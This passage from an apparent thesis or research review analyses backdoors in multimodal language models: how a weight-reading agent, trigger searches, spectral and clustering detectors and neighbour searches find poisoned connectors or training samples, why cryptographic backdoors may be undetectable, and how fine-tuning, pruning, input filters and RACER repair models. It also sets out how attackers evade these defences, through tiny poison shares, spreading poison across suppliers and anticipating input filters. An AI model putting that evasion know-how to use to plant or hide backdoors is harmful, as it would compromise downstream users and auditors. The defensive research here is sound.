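The thesis also includes AttenTD, a whole-model detector that needs no clean copy. It inserts neutral words into 80 fixed sentences and flags a model if one of the words captures the attention of certain heads in enough of the sentences. It classified 93–97% of film-review models correctly, but its accuracy was only 50–67% on models with Lyu's strengthened backdoors. Lyu points out that AttenTD can try only the words on its list, so it may have failed because the triggers weren't on the list rather than because attention looked normal.

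### An agent that reads only the weights

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses neither a clean copy nor images. They gave a language-model agent read-only access to a vision-language model's weights, without the ability to run the model, and asked whether someone had edited the weights. The agent flagged every backdoored model and cleared every clean one.

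Other agents had written the backdoors directly into the weights, without any training. The auditing agent's notes describe three patterns in the edited models:

- A few layers contained unusually large weights or simple, concentrated changes, while the layers around them looked smooth.
- Weights in the encoder and the connector carried a signal through channels that the model otherwise hardly used.
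- Weights in the language model favoured particular output words, such as "Safe", and suppressed others, such as "Unsafe".

Clean models can also have very large weights, so when the agent found some, it checked whether they were a normal feature of the architecture or formed a pathway used only to produce one output word.

The result is striking but rests on few models. The paper describes seven edited models, and catching all seven is compatible with a true positive rate as low as 59%. The paper does not give the number of clean models. If they were the five public models used to make the edited ones, the false positive rate could be as high as about 52%. The agent also never examined a backdoor introduced by training.

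Trained backdoors are probably harder to find this way, because training makes small changes to many weights. In Wang and colleagues' image-poisoned connector, the change was 6.4% as large as the original weights. Suppose a matrix of 4,096 equally long rows changes by that proportion, at right angles to its original weights. If the change is spread evenly over all the rows, each becomes only 0.2% longer. If it is spread evenly over just ten rows, those become 64% longer, and an auditor could notice them without having seen the original. The trained projectors in *ProjLens* looked more like the first case, with no obvious group of trigger neurons.

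Backdoor training leaves traces in a model's weights, but they are easier to detect by comparison with other models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared small backdoored text models with their base model and a few clean fine-tunes, and used the differences to rank the words in the vocabulary. The top word was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Without the clean fine-tunes, the ranking was nearly useless, because fine-tunes of the same base model change in similar ways.

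Backdoors written directly into a model's weights may still escape detection, despite the agent's success. Khilar cites proofs, based on cryptographic assumptions, that someone who constructs a network's weights can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection of them. One of these results covers vision transformers, the type of encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The proofs apply to constructed weights and not to poisoned training, so in principle a careful editor can hide a backdoor better than someone who only poisons data. The edits the agent found were conspicuous because their makers had tried to keep the model working and the trigger faint, but had not tried to fool an auditor of the weights.

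If only the connector is poisoned, an agent would also have less evidence. The encoder and the language model would be clean, so the agent could not use the routes through the encoder or a bias towards particular words. LLaVA-1.5's projector is also too small to have a run of similar layers to compare, although the agent could still compare the rows within each weight matrix. A useful test would be to mix Wang and colleagues' poisoned connectors with cleanly tuned ones and ask the agent to sort them.

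### Searching for a feared behaviour

A defender who knows the attacker's aim, such as making the model answer harmful requests, can run the model and try to elicit that behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored text models to study this situation. The defender has the weights but no training data, clean copy or trigger.

In the simplest method, the researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Searches that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

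The researchers put the planted trigger on the list, so the look-up results show that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that the defender would think of trying it. A high score can also be meaningless. The trigger ranked first on one backdoored safety classifier, but 97% of the random tokens changed that model's verdict to "safe". Hughes and colleagues note that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself.

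To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly the input and the model's later weights interact in producing a behaviour such as refusal. If B is the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, x the input and θ the weights, the interaction is

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures its strength. For each candidate token c, they computed

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c.

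A trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, so ρ should fall. Keeping only tokens with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers. But the graph behind this claim averages the triggers over several attacks and shows only one point per model size. The paper's description of the method also sets the limit at 0.70, not 0.80. Some individual triggers might therefore fail the test.

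The look-up is hard to apply to a connector because there is no vocabulary of images. A defender could assemble a library of patches, icons, noise patterns and artistic styles, which might catch triggers like those in *ProjLens*. A candidate needn't match the trigger exactly if the backdoor generalises. In one text model with a backdoor triggered by mentions of Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. The search takes a lot of computation, since testing 24,000 candidates with 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million answers per model.

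Constructing a trigger with gradients would raise the jailbreak problem again. Wang and colleagues found that altered images can force a chosen answer even through a clean connector, so finding such an image is weak evidence of a backdoor. The ratio ρ might help, because a defender can compute it for image vectors as well as words, but nobody has tested it on a poisoned connector.

### Three untested checks for connectors

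Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to examine a connector without a trusted reference: running clean inputs through it, checking whether different kinds of input give consistent results, and probing for leakage of a target output. They neither tested these nor described a procedure. Their own attack is a hard case for all three, because its target sentence never appeared on clean inputs.

**Clean-input probing.** A defender who shows the model ordinary photographs and reads its answers would most likely find nothing. The probability of the target sentence might still rise, as it did in *ProjLens*, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it. Their test images excluded the photograph they used to plant the backdoor. That photograph and its variants should still produce the target sentence, given a suitable prompt. The attack uses public datasets, so a defender who tested the model on those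 datasets could find the photograph. At one second per answer, 100,000 photographs would take about 28 hours on one machine. An attacker can defeat this check by using a private photograph.

A backdoor can also be harder to plant if it must leave no trace on clean inputs. When Hughes and colleagues trained text models to stay close to the original on clean inputs, backdoors that suppress refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this constraint. Backdoors that make answers negative still worked about 68% of the time on the three smaller models, while the largest model lost much of its general ability. Wang and colleagues' attack shows that a connector backdoor can meet a similar constraint, so finding no trace on clean inputs is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

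The defender could check **cross-modal consistency** by giving the system a photograph of a dog, a recording of barking and the word "dog", then comparing the representations or the answers. This check has somewhat better prospects, because Wang and colleagues measured leakage only with the kind of input they had used for poisoning. An image-poisoned connector might in theory leak on audio. The text-poisoned connector is the most interesting to test, because clean images lie closer to its hidden region (average cosine similarity 0.47) than clean text does (0.36).

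The text-poisoned connector also behaved differently on clean text, where the ROUGE-L score for its answers rose from 0.176 to 0.243. A consistency check might detect a change of this size if answers to the other kinds of input did not improve as well. But harmless tuning should improve answers too, so the check would also need a cleanly tuned connector as a baseline.

**Target-leakage probes** look for a particular output, so they suit a defender who fears something specific, such as a moderation system that labels dangerous images as safe. Testing ordinary inputs with varied prompts is a reasonable start, but zero leakage suggests that this will rarely succeed against this attack. Searching the language model's input space for vectors that produce the feared output does not help, because the language model is clean and unchanged, and those vectors would produce the same output behind any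 connector. The poisoned connector changes only which inputs are mapped to those vectors.

A more informative probe might look for one small alteration that forces the same output from many different images. Wang and colleagues tried this with a clean connector, and the success rate was zero for images and audio but 97% for text embeddings. If one alteration worked on most images with a suspect connector, the result would be hard to explain as an ordinary jailbreak. Wang and colleagues did not try the probe on a poisoned connector, so it is not known whether the hidden region makes such an alteration possible.

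## How few poisoned samples are enough to escape detection?

A few hundred poisoned samples can implant a backdoor, even in a training set of several hundred thousand. At that share, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering have little signal to detect, because both rely on the poison causing much of the variation in the data. Methods that compare each sample with its nearest neighbours can work with far fewer poisoned samples. But someone who downloads a finished connector never sees the training data, so the number of poisoned samples in it makes no difference to them.

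### The variance that a pool adds

Suppose that poisoned samples make up a share e of the data, and that their average representation lies a distance D from the clean average. Draw a line through the two averages and measure positions along it, with the clean average at 0 and the poisoned average at D. The average of the whole dataset is then at eD. The clean average lies eD from this point and the poisoned average (1 − e)D. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives

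(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D².

This is the variance that the gap between the groups adds along the line. In other directions it adds nothing.

A spectral detector uses SVD to find the direction in which the data varies most. Let s² be the ordinary variance along the line and λ the largest variance that clean samples have in any direction. The poison determines the leading direction only if

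s² + e(1 − e)D² > λ.

This assumes that both groups are equally spread out and that clean variation along the line is unrelated to variation in the leading clean direction.

With λ = 1, a negligible s² and D = 5, poisoning 10% of the samples adds a variance of 0.09 × 25 = 2.25, and the shift stands out clearly. Poisoning 1% adds only about 0.25, and the leading direction is the same as in clean data. The added variance equals λ when e(1 − e) = 0.04, which corresponds to a poisoned share e of about 4.2%.

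| Poisoned share | Variance added when D = 5 | Smallest D that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 1.19 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 10.1 |
| 0.2% | 0.05 | 22.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.0025 | 100 |

For small pools, the required distance grows as 1/√e, where e is the pool's share, so a pool with a hundredth of the share must be about ten times as far away. Tran and colleagues proved a guarantee for Spectral Signatures that depends on the share in the same way but requires a distance about 2.4 times as large.

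When there are too few poisoned samples to reach the threshold, the detector ranks samples by something unrelated to the trigger, such as lighting. With 100 poisoned samples among 10,000, Spectral Signatures would remove 150 samples. If the poisoned samples vary in lighting as much as the others, only one or two of the 150 removed would be poisoned.

Rescaling the data, as *SPECTRE* does, can help. If s² is 0.01, the 1% pool raises the rescaled variance along the line from 1 to about 26, while the lighting direction stays at 1.

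A defender can also raise the poisoned share by analyzing each supplier's data separately. Suppose a company has 350,000 samples, 700 of them poisoned, and all 700 came from one contractor who supplied 10,000 samples. The poisoned share is 0.2% of the whole set but 7% of that contractor's batch. With D = 5, the added variance rises from 0.05 to 1.6, which is above the threshold if the batch otherwise varies like the whole set. The gain disappears if the attacker spreads the poisoned samples over many suppliers.

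### Why two-way clustering splits the clean data

K-means divides the data into two groups to minimize the variance within them. Separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones reduces this variance by e(1 − e)D². Cutting the clean data in half along its leading direction reduces it by 2λ/π, or about 0.64λ, if the variation follows a bell curve. The split with the larger reduction is better by the k-means criterion.

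In the example with λ = 1 and D = 5, separating the poison reduces the within-cluster variance by 2.25 when the poisoned share is 10%, but by only 0.25 when it is 1%. K-means therefore isolates the poison at 10% but splits the clean data in half at 1%. The switch happens at about 2.6%, somewhat below the spectral threshold. When k-means splits the clean data, each half gets about half of the poison if the poisoned samples vary like clean ones in the direction of the split. The size test from Activation Clustering would then be misleading, because it treats two groups of similar size as a sign of clean data.

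A mixed training set makes this worse. If half of the clean samples are photographs and half are scanned documents, and the two groups lie 4 units apart, separating them removes 0.25 × 16 = 4. A pool of poisoned samples at a distance of 5 units would have to make up 20% of the data to match that.

Fitting two bell curves to an attention measurement can fail in a similar way, so TCAP allows up to five. When Liu and colleagues limited it to two, its F1 score against a blended-picture trigger fell from 95–99% to 49–66%, even though 10% of the samples were poisoned.

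### Searching for close neighbours

A density search such as DBSCAN could find the 50 variants of one sample in Wang and colleagues' poisoned pool, because the variants' post-connector representations lie close together. Whether there are 450 or 500,000 other samples makes little difference, because a density search depends mainly on the number of samples in the pool. Covariance depends instead on the pool's share of the data.

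The search takes little compute. The first stage of LLaVA-1.5's training used 558,000 images, and a set that size contains about 156 billion pairs of images. A modern graphics processor could compare their averaged representations in minutes, and an approximate index would need far fewer comparisons.

A reviewer would still have to tell the poisoned pool from innocent near-duplicates. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes one such set in CC3M, 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes that all have the same caption. Fifty near-identical photographs captioned "This is a backdoor" would be easy to recognise as poisoned, but fifty with a plausible wrong caption would be harder.

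A near-duplicate search also fails if the attacker adds a trigger to many different photographs. The CLIP study tested such pools by looking for isolated images instead of close matches. For each image, it measured the distance to the 16th-nearest neighbour in a random batch of 2,048 samples. The table gives the AUROC for a patch trigger, using this distance and a simplified local outlier factor.

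| Poisoned share | Expected number in the batch | Distance to neighbour | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10%, using the 256th neighbour | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Unlike a covariance detector, both scores work when 0.01% of samples are poisoned and weaken when 10% are. Using the 256th neighbour instead of the 16th restores the signal at 10%, because it reaches past the about 205 poisoned samples in the batch.

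When very few samples are poisoned, even an excellent detector flags far more clean samples than poisoned ones. The researchers had 2.3 million image–text pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means about 230 poisoned pairs. At a TPR of 95%, the neighbour distance had an FPR of 0.32%, so it would flag about 219 poisoned pairs and 7,400 clean ones. These false alarms hardly matter for cleaning a dataset of this size. When the researchers discarded the most suspicious 10% of all pairs and retrained CLIP, the patch trigger's ASR fell from 100% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%.

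These figures are for ResNet-50 encoders. With a Vision Transformer and 0.1% of the samples poisoned, the neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.985 and an FPR of 6.2% at the same TPR. For clean-label poison, the AUROC was only 0.69, though that backdoor worked 19% of the time. The study suggests filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder the developer wants.

All of these encoders were trained on the poisoned data. Connector developers usually have a clean encoder, and nobody has shown that tuning only the connector isolates poisoned samples to the same degree. Attackers can also design poisoned samples to reduce latent separability, as Qi and colleagues showed with classifiers.

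### Count and rate

Wang and colleagues' attack needs only 50 poisoned samples, but they mixed these with 450 clean samples, so the poisoning rate was 10%. Their results don't show that the attack works at a low poisoning rate.

The difference is large for a covariance detector. Clean images lay an average of 3.9 units from the centre of the image-planted backdoor's region, so the distance D between the two averages can't be much more than that. At a rate of 10%, the poison adds a variance of at most about 1.4. If the same 50 samples were mixed with 558,000 clean ones, the rate would be 0.009% and the added variance about a thousand times smaller. The attack might not work at that rate, since the connector would train on poisoned samples so rarely.

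Evidence from text models suggests that the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. One hundred documents did not work reliably.

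If connectors behaved the same way, covariance detectors would get steadily worse as datasets grew. In the earlier example, 250 poisoned samples among 10,000 would stand out at a distance of 6.4. Among 665,000, the size of LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning set, the distance would have to be about 52. The comparison with text is loose, however, because a document may contain hundreds of poisoned tokens and the text models learned from scratch, whereas a connector joins two pretrained models.

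*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest multimodal evidence. They tuned the layers that combine images and text on a mixed dataset of 350,000 examples. With 0.2% of the examples poisoned, or about 700 samples, the ASR reached 97%. That rate is low, but the count is much larger than Wang and colleagues used. Liang, Liang and colleagues did not test whether a detector could find the poisoned samples.

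Neither number alone determines whether an attack succeeds. In another of their experiments, with text triggers at a rate of 0.5%, the ASR ranged from under 5% to over 99% depending on the trigger. The match between training and test images also matters. When Liang and colleagues poisoned 5% of a dataset of images redrawn in an Expressionist style, a patch trigger worked on 7.7% of ordinary photographs, while a picture blended into the photograph worked on 99.2%. A defender therefore can't name a number of poisoned samples below which a dataset is safe.

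| Study | Poisoned samples | Rate | ASR without defence | Test of a pool detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, text models | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest model | Worked reliably | None |
| *Detecting Backdoor Samples*, CLIP | About 230 | 0.01% | 100% | AUROC 0.998 |
| Liang and colleagues, vision-language models | About 700 | 0.2% | 97% | None |
| Wang and colleagues, connector only | 50 | 10% | 99.5% for image inputs | None |

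None of these detectors helps a developer who downloads Wang and colleagues' connector, because only the supplier could search the training data, and here the supplier is the attacker. The attacker also has no reason to keep the poisoning rate low. It could be 10% or 50%, as long as the finished connector behaves normally and its weights don't look suspicious.

### Detectors at their lowest tested rates

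Researchers have mostly tested filters for MLLM fine-tuning data on large pools of poisoned samples. Rong and colleagues tested BYE, which looks for concentrated attention, only at a poisoning rate of 10%. They expect its mixture of Gaussians to work better than k-means when poisoned samples are scarce. At 10%, the two methods' F1 scores differed by no more than 3.4 percentage points, so the results give little indication of how the methods would compare at 1%.

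TCAP tested poisoning rates as low as 5%, or about 311 of the 6,218 ScienceQA samples. With LLaVA-NeXT, it found every sample with a patch and made no false alarms. For SIG, a faint wave pattern, its F1 was 93% at a 20% poisoning rate, 96% at 15%, 90% at 10% and 82% at 5%. At 5%, it missed about 55 poisoned samples and flagged about 59 clean ones.

Liang and colleagues' attack worked with 0.2% of the examples poisoned, one twenty-fifth of the 5% rate that Liu and colleagues call extremely low. If TCAP kept the same error rates on 350,000 examples with 700 poisoned, it would miss about 124 of the poisoned examples and discard some 3,500 clean ones. These estimates may be optimistic, because the second peak that TCAP looks for would be much smaller. Nobody has tested whether the 124 missed examples could still implant the backdoor.

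CleanSight still caught at least 97% of triggered inputs at a poisoning rate of 1%. It examines incoming images and does not search for the poisoned samples, so using fewer of them can make an attack harder to detect only by weakening the backdoor.

The older clustering methods can also fail at poisoning rates where the variance formula predicts they should work. Khaddaj and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Tran and colleagues used. They removed the samples each defence flagged, trained a new classifier and measured its accuracy on images with the trigger. High accuracy means the backdoor is gone. A clean-label attack poisons images without changing their correct labels.

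| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral Signatures | Strongest-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, test 1 | 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Changed labels, test 2 | 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | Not given | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Changed labels, test 3 | 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 45.3% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Changed labels, test 4 | 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | Not given | 13.3% | 83.7% |
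| Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 80.7% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

The percentages in the table are shares of the whole dataset. If all the relabelled images went into one class, 1.5% would be about 13% of that class and 5% about a third. That many poisoned images should add plenty of variance, yet Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures left the backdoor almost intact at 5%. In Tran and colleagues' own tests of Spectral Signatures, at most seven of 500 poisoned images remained. Differences in networks, triggers and settings could explain the conflict. Even a detector that finds the right direction can leave enough poisoned samples to implant the backdoor.

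The last column shows the results for Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector. It worked in every test, but required training 100,000 classifiers each time, which is infeasible for an MLLM. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which takes far less computation, brought accuracy above 82% in seven of the eight tests and to 71.3% in the other. It relies on the assumption that learning from poisoned samples does not help a model with clean ones.

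The strongest-feature detector also had trouble with a large pool. In test 2, the dataset contained 2,500 poisoned images, and each classifier trained on a random half of the data. The detector measures strength by the effect of adding one more example, which was close to zero because each half already contained about 1,250 poisoned images. The AUROC, calculated with knowledge of which images were poisoned, was only 0.609. Training on 30% of the data raised it to 0.993. A pool can therefore escape detection by being too large or too small, depending on the detector.

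### Triggers and natural features

The 798 birthday cake pictures in CC3M, about 0.03% of the data, show how a backdoor can arise without an attacker. The CLIP researchers suspected that models had learned to connect the pictures with their shared caption, so they reconstructed a trigger from two models, their own trained on CC3M and a public one trained on the larger CC12M. When they added the reconstructed patterns to other images, 92.4% and 98.9% of the images matched the cake caption. As a check, they used the same procedure twice to construct a trigger for "great white shark", and those patterns worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images.

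A detector that flags these pictures has found a real weakness, but not an attack. This is why Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs assumptions. Their evidence is mainly examples. Besides the hats and the tennis ball, they cite antlers, which make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer" when added to another picture.

The argument assumes that the defender knows nothing about how natural images are distributed and that the attacker may use any trigger, so it does not prove that every backdoor is undetectable. For example, a person can tell that "a pink elephant flying in the sky" is the wrong caption for a photograph of a street, but the argument assumes a defender without that kind of knowledge.

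Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption can fail:

- **Poisoned samples form a separate group in latent space.** An adaptive attacker can violate this.
- **The trigger has a certain shape or size.** A hat on a cat need not fit the description.
- **Poisoned samples do not help the model with clean ones.** A clean-label attack can use samples that do.
- **Common features are enough for good performance.** Real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples.

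The last of these assumptions supports defences that guarantee safety up to a certain number of poisoned samples. Such a defence can divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. A poisoned sample can change at most one vote. If 1,000 models classify an image, with 700 votes for the correct answer and 200 for the runner-up, an attacker would need at least 250 poisoned samples, each in a different part, to produce a tie.

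The guarantee holds for any trigger, but the models perform worse because each sees so little data. Dividing LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 tuning samples into 1,000 parts would leave each model with only 665. Voting is also harder when the answers are free text, because two correct captions may share no wording. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, these methods can guarantee safety against only very small numbers of poisoned samples.

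Their own detector is also guaranteed to find exactly the poisoned samples if the trigger is stronger, by a large enough margin, than every other feature that appears in the same number of samples. The required margin grows in proportion to the size of the pool, and also with the error in the estimates of feature strength. The proof also assumes that the software finds an exact solution to an optimisation problem, which is NP-hard in general. The practical version uses an approximate search, and its AUROC over the eight tests ranged from 0.744 to 0.955.

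### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A stronger kind of result comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who trains a model for someone else. They prove two main results, which differ in what the defender can examine.

The first concerns a defender who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test of this kind can distinguish the backdoored version from the original. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. It doesn't cover a defender who reads the weights, because the signature check might be visible there.

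The second result holds even if the defender can read all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. In one of these, a layer of random weights processes the input, and training changes only the layer after it. The attacker uses clean data and the correct training procedure, but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can solve.

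In both results, the attacker needs no poisoned data. The second proof does not apply directly to LLaVA-1.5's projector, which also has one hidden layer, because training changes both of the projector's layers. The results also do not imply that the backdoors in *ProjLens* or in Wang and colleagues' study are undetectable, since neither study uses such a construction.

The second result exposes a gap in using reproducible training to check a supplier. If the supplier chose the random starting weights, someone who repeats the run with the same weights will reproduce the backdoor, and the check will pass. To close this gap, the buyer would have to choose the random seed before the supplier starts training, or the supplier would have to prove that the random numbers were drawn honestly.

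## Can a poisoned model be repaired?

Since some backdoors may escape every practical test, a defender might repair every model they download without first checking it for backdoors. Repair means changing the weights so that triggers stop working while the model keeps its normal abilities. Recent methods achieve this almost completely for common triggers such as patches and blended pictures. But Wang and colleagues' connector backdoor survived most of the simple repairs they tried, and nobody has tested the newer methods on it.

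### Fine-tuning and pruning a connector

Wang and colleagues tried two standard repairs on the PandaGPT connector they had poisoned with an image. Fine-tuning trains the connector further on clean captioned photographs to try to make it unlearn the backdoor. Fine-pruning removes the parts of the connector that are inactive on clean data or look suspicious, and may then train the rest. They measured normal ability with SPICE, which scores whether a caption gives the right objects, attributes and relations. The poisoned connector scored 0.185 before any repair.

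| Repair | Caption score | ASR, images | ASR, audio | ASR, text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1 pass over the data | 0.175 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 10 passes | 0.191 | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 passes | 0.188 | 81.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Pruning 10% | 0.181 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Pruning 20% | 0.173 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Pruning 30% | 0.171 | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
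| Pruning 40% | 0.165 | 4.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean photographs slightly improved the captions but hardly affected the backdoor. The connector never maps clean photographs to the hidden region of latent space, so training on them does little to change which inputs it maps there.

The 81% is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues made the model produce the target sentence for 81.5% of images even with a clean connector, when the attacker had feedback from the full model. The language model is also unchanged, so an attacker who could see the repaired connector could aim new inputs at the same hidden region. In practice the attacker has only the published version, so the most useful test would check whether inputs made for that version still work after the repair. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they used such inputs or made new ones for each repaired connector.

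They regard the loss of caption quality from heavy pruning as a clear drawback. The SPICE score falls by 0.020, or about 11%, which would matter to a company that sells captions but might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs. Most of the loss occurs by 30% pruning, when the backdoor still works. Pruning another ten percentage points lowers the score by only 0.006 more and removes most of the backdoor. Further training after pruning might recover some of the quality, since fine-tuning alone raised the score. But SPICE measures only captions, so the effect on answering questions or understanding audio could be larger.

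A bigger problem is knowing when to stop. Wang and colleagues could measure the ASR after each step, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can measure only the caption score. Stopping at 30% would have caused most of the loss in caption score and given almost no protection, and another connector might need 50%. An ASR of 4% still matters if the attacker can send many images, because 50 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

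Fine-tuning is also unpredictable against ordinary triggers. Two studies tested it on LLaVA-1.5 projectors with a blended-picture trigger and a captioning task. It reduced the ASR from 95.4% to zero in *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but only from 97.9% to 93.2% in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

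### Filtering the input

A company can also leave the connector alone and filter every incoming image to disrupt the attacker's alterations. Wang and colleagues tested three such filters on the same poisoned connector. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blurring smooths it, and reducing the bit depth leaves fewer possible shades of each colour. The last column of the table gives the ASR for an attacker who expects the filter.

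| Filter | Caption score | ASR, filter unexpected | ASR, filter expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.179 | 0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.182 | 0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.180 | 0% | 82.5% |
| Blur, weak | 0.179 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Blur, medium | 0.174 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Blur, strong | 0.170 | 0% | 97.0% |
| 6 bits per colour | 0.178 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5 bits per colour | 0.180 | 82.0% | 98.8% |
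| 4 bits per colour | 0.181 | 0% | 99.0% |

JPEG compression takes almost no computation and stops every attack by someone who didn't expect it, so it's worth using. But many services already compress uploaded images, so a competent attacker would probably allow for it. A company might do better by choosing a filter at random for each request. Wang and colleagues tested only attackers who knew exactly which filter they faced.

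### Smoothing the path through the layers

RACER, a method that Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Equal*, developed, repairs a whole MLLM without a clean reference. As a language model processes its input, each token's vector passes through many layers and usually changes direction a little at each one. Wei and colleagues measure this change as

I = 1 − cos(h, h′),

where h is the token's vector at one layer and h′ its vector at the next. The value is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In backdoored models, triggers caused unusually large turns in the deeper layers. In the two cases that the study examines in detail, an image trigger affected mainly the image tokens and a text trigger affected mainly the text tokens.

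An average over all tokens can hide the effect of a text trigger, because image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens. Suppose a request to LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens and 24 text tokens, and a trigger word raises I by 0.1 for every text token. The average over all 600 tokens rises by only 0.004. RACER therefore averages the image tokens and the text tokens separately, multiplies the text average by a weight, and adds the two. With the weight of 4 that Wei and colleagues chose for LLaVA-1.5, the same trigger raises this sum by 0.4.

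The repair needs 100 clean samples and goes through them several times. For each one, it takes two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and search for a small change to the vectors entering the language model that makes the total as large as possible in the deeper layers.
2. Adjust the weights so that the total becomes small despite that change, while the model still gives the right answer to the unaltered sample.

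In symbols, the repair looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) + α · max I(θ, δ),

where L is the model's error on clean samples, I is now the weighted total, and the maximum is over all changes δ up to a fixed size. The number α sets the balance between the two aims. The worst change that the software can find stands in for the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

The tests covered 36 combinations of three models, six triggers and two attacker goals. The triggers were a patch, a blended picture, a wave pattern, a rare word, a fixed sentence, and a patch combined with a word. The attacker wanted the model either to add a phrase to its answer or to refuse. RACER reduced the average ASR from 98.6% to 1.1% and reached 0% in 32 combinations. The highest remaining ASR was 20.4%, for a blended picture that made LLaVA-1.5 add a phrase. Each test used 250 triggered inputs, so a result of 0%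 is compatible with a true ASR of up to about 1.5%.

Plain fine-tuning on the same 100 samples did much worse, and it left nearly every backdoor intact when the trigger included text. Removing half of the model's weights suppressed many more backdoors but lowered accuracy on questions about photographs by 9 to 13 percentage points.

RACER itself has a small effect on normal ability. The table shows accuracy on 300 questions from VQAv2 and CIDEr scores for 300 captions. The last two columns show results for models without a backdoor, to which Wei and colleagues applied RACER or fine-tuning alone.

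| Model | Questions, backdoored model | Captions, backdoored model | Questions, clean model after RACER | Questions, clean model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.9% → 70.7% | 86.6 → 90.7 | −2.5 points | +0.8 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.5% → 77.7% | 111.1 → 106.4 | −2.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.0% → 78.9% | 81.9 → 86.6 | −2.6 points | +2.2 points |

Wei and colleagues call the effect on clean models marginal. A drop of 2.5 points is only seven or eight of the 300 questions, but it was almost the same for all three models, so it is probably real. Fine-tuning on the 100 clean samples improves the model by itself, which partly hides the drop caused by the repair. The repaired model scores 3.0 to 4.8 points lower than a clean model that was only fine-tuned on those samples.

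The weight for text tokens matters a great deal. With equal weights for text and images, the refusal backdoors still worked between 49% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. Wei and colleagues hand-picked the weight and the first layer to include for each model, then used those settings for all 12 of its backdoors. Someone with an unfamiliar model would have to guess these settings or plant backdoors of their own to find good ones. Wei and colleagues discuss attackers who know about RACER but did not test RACER against such attacks.

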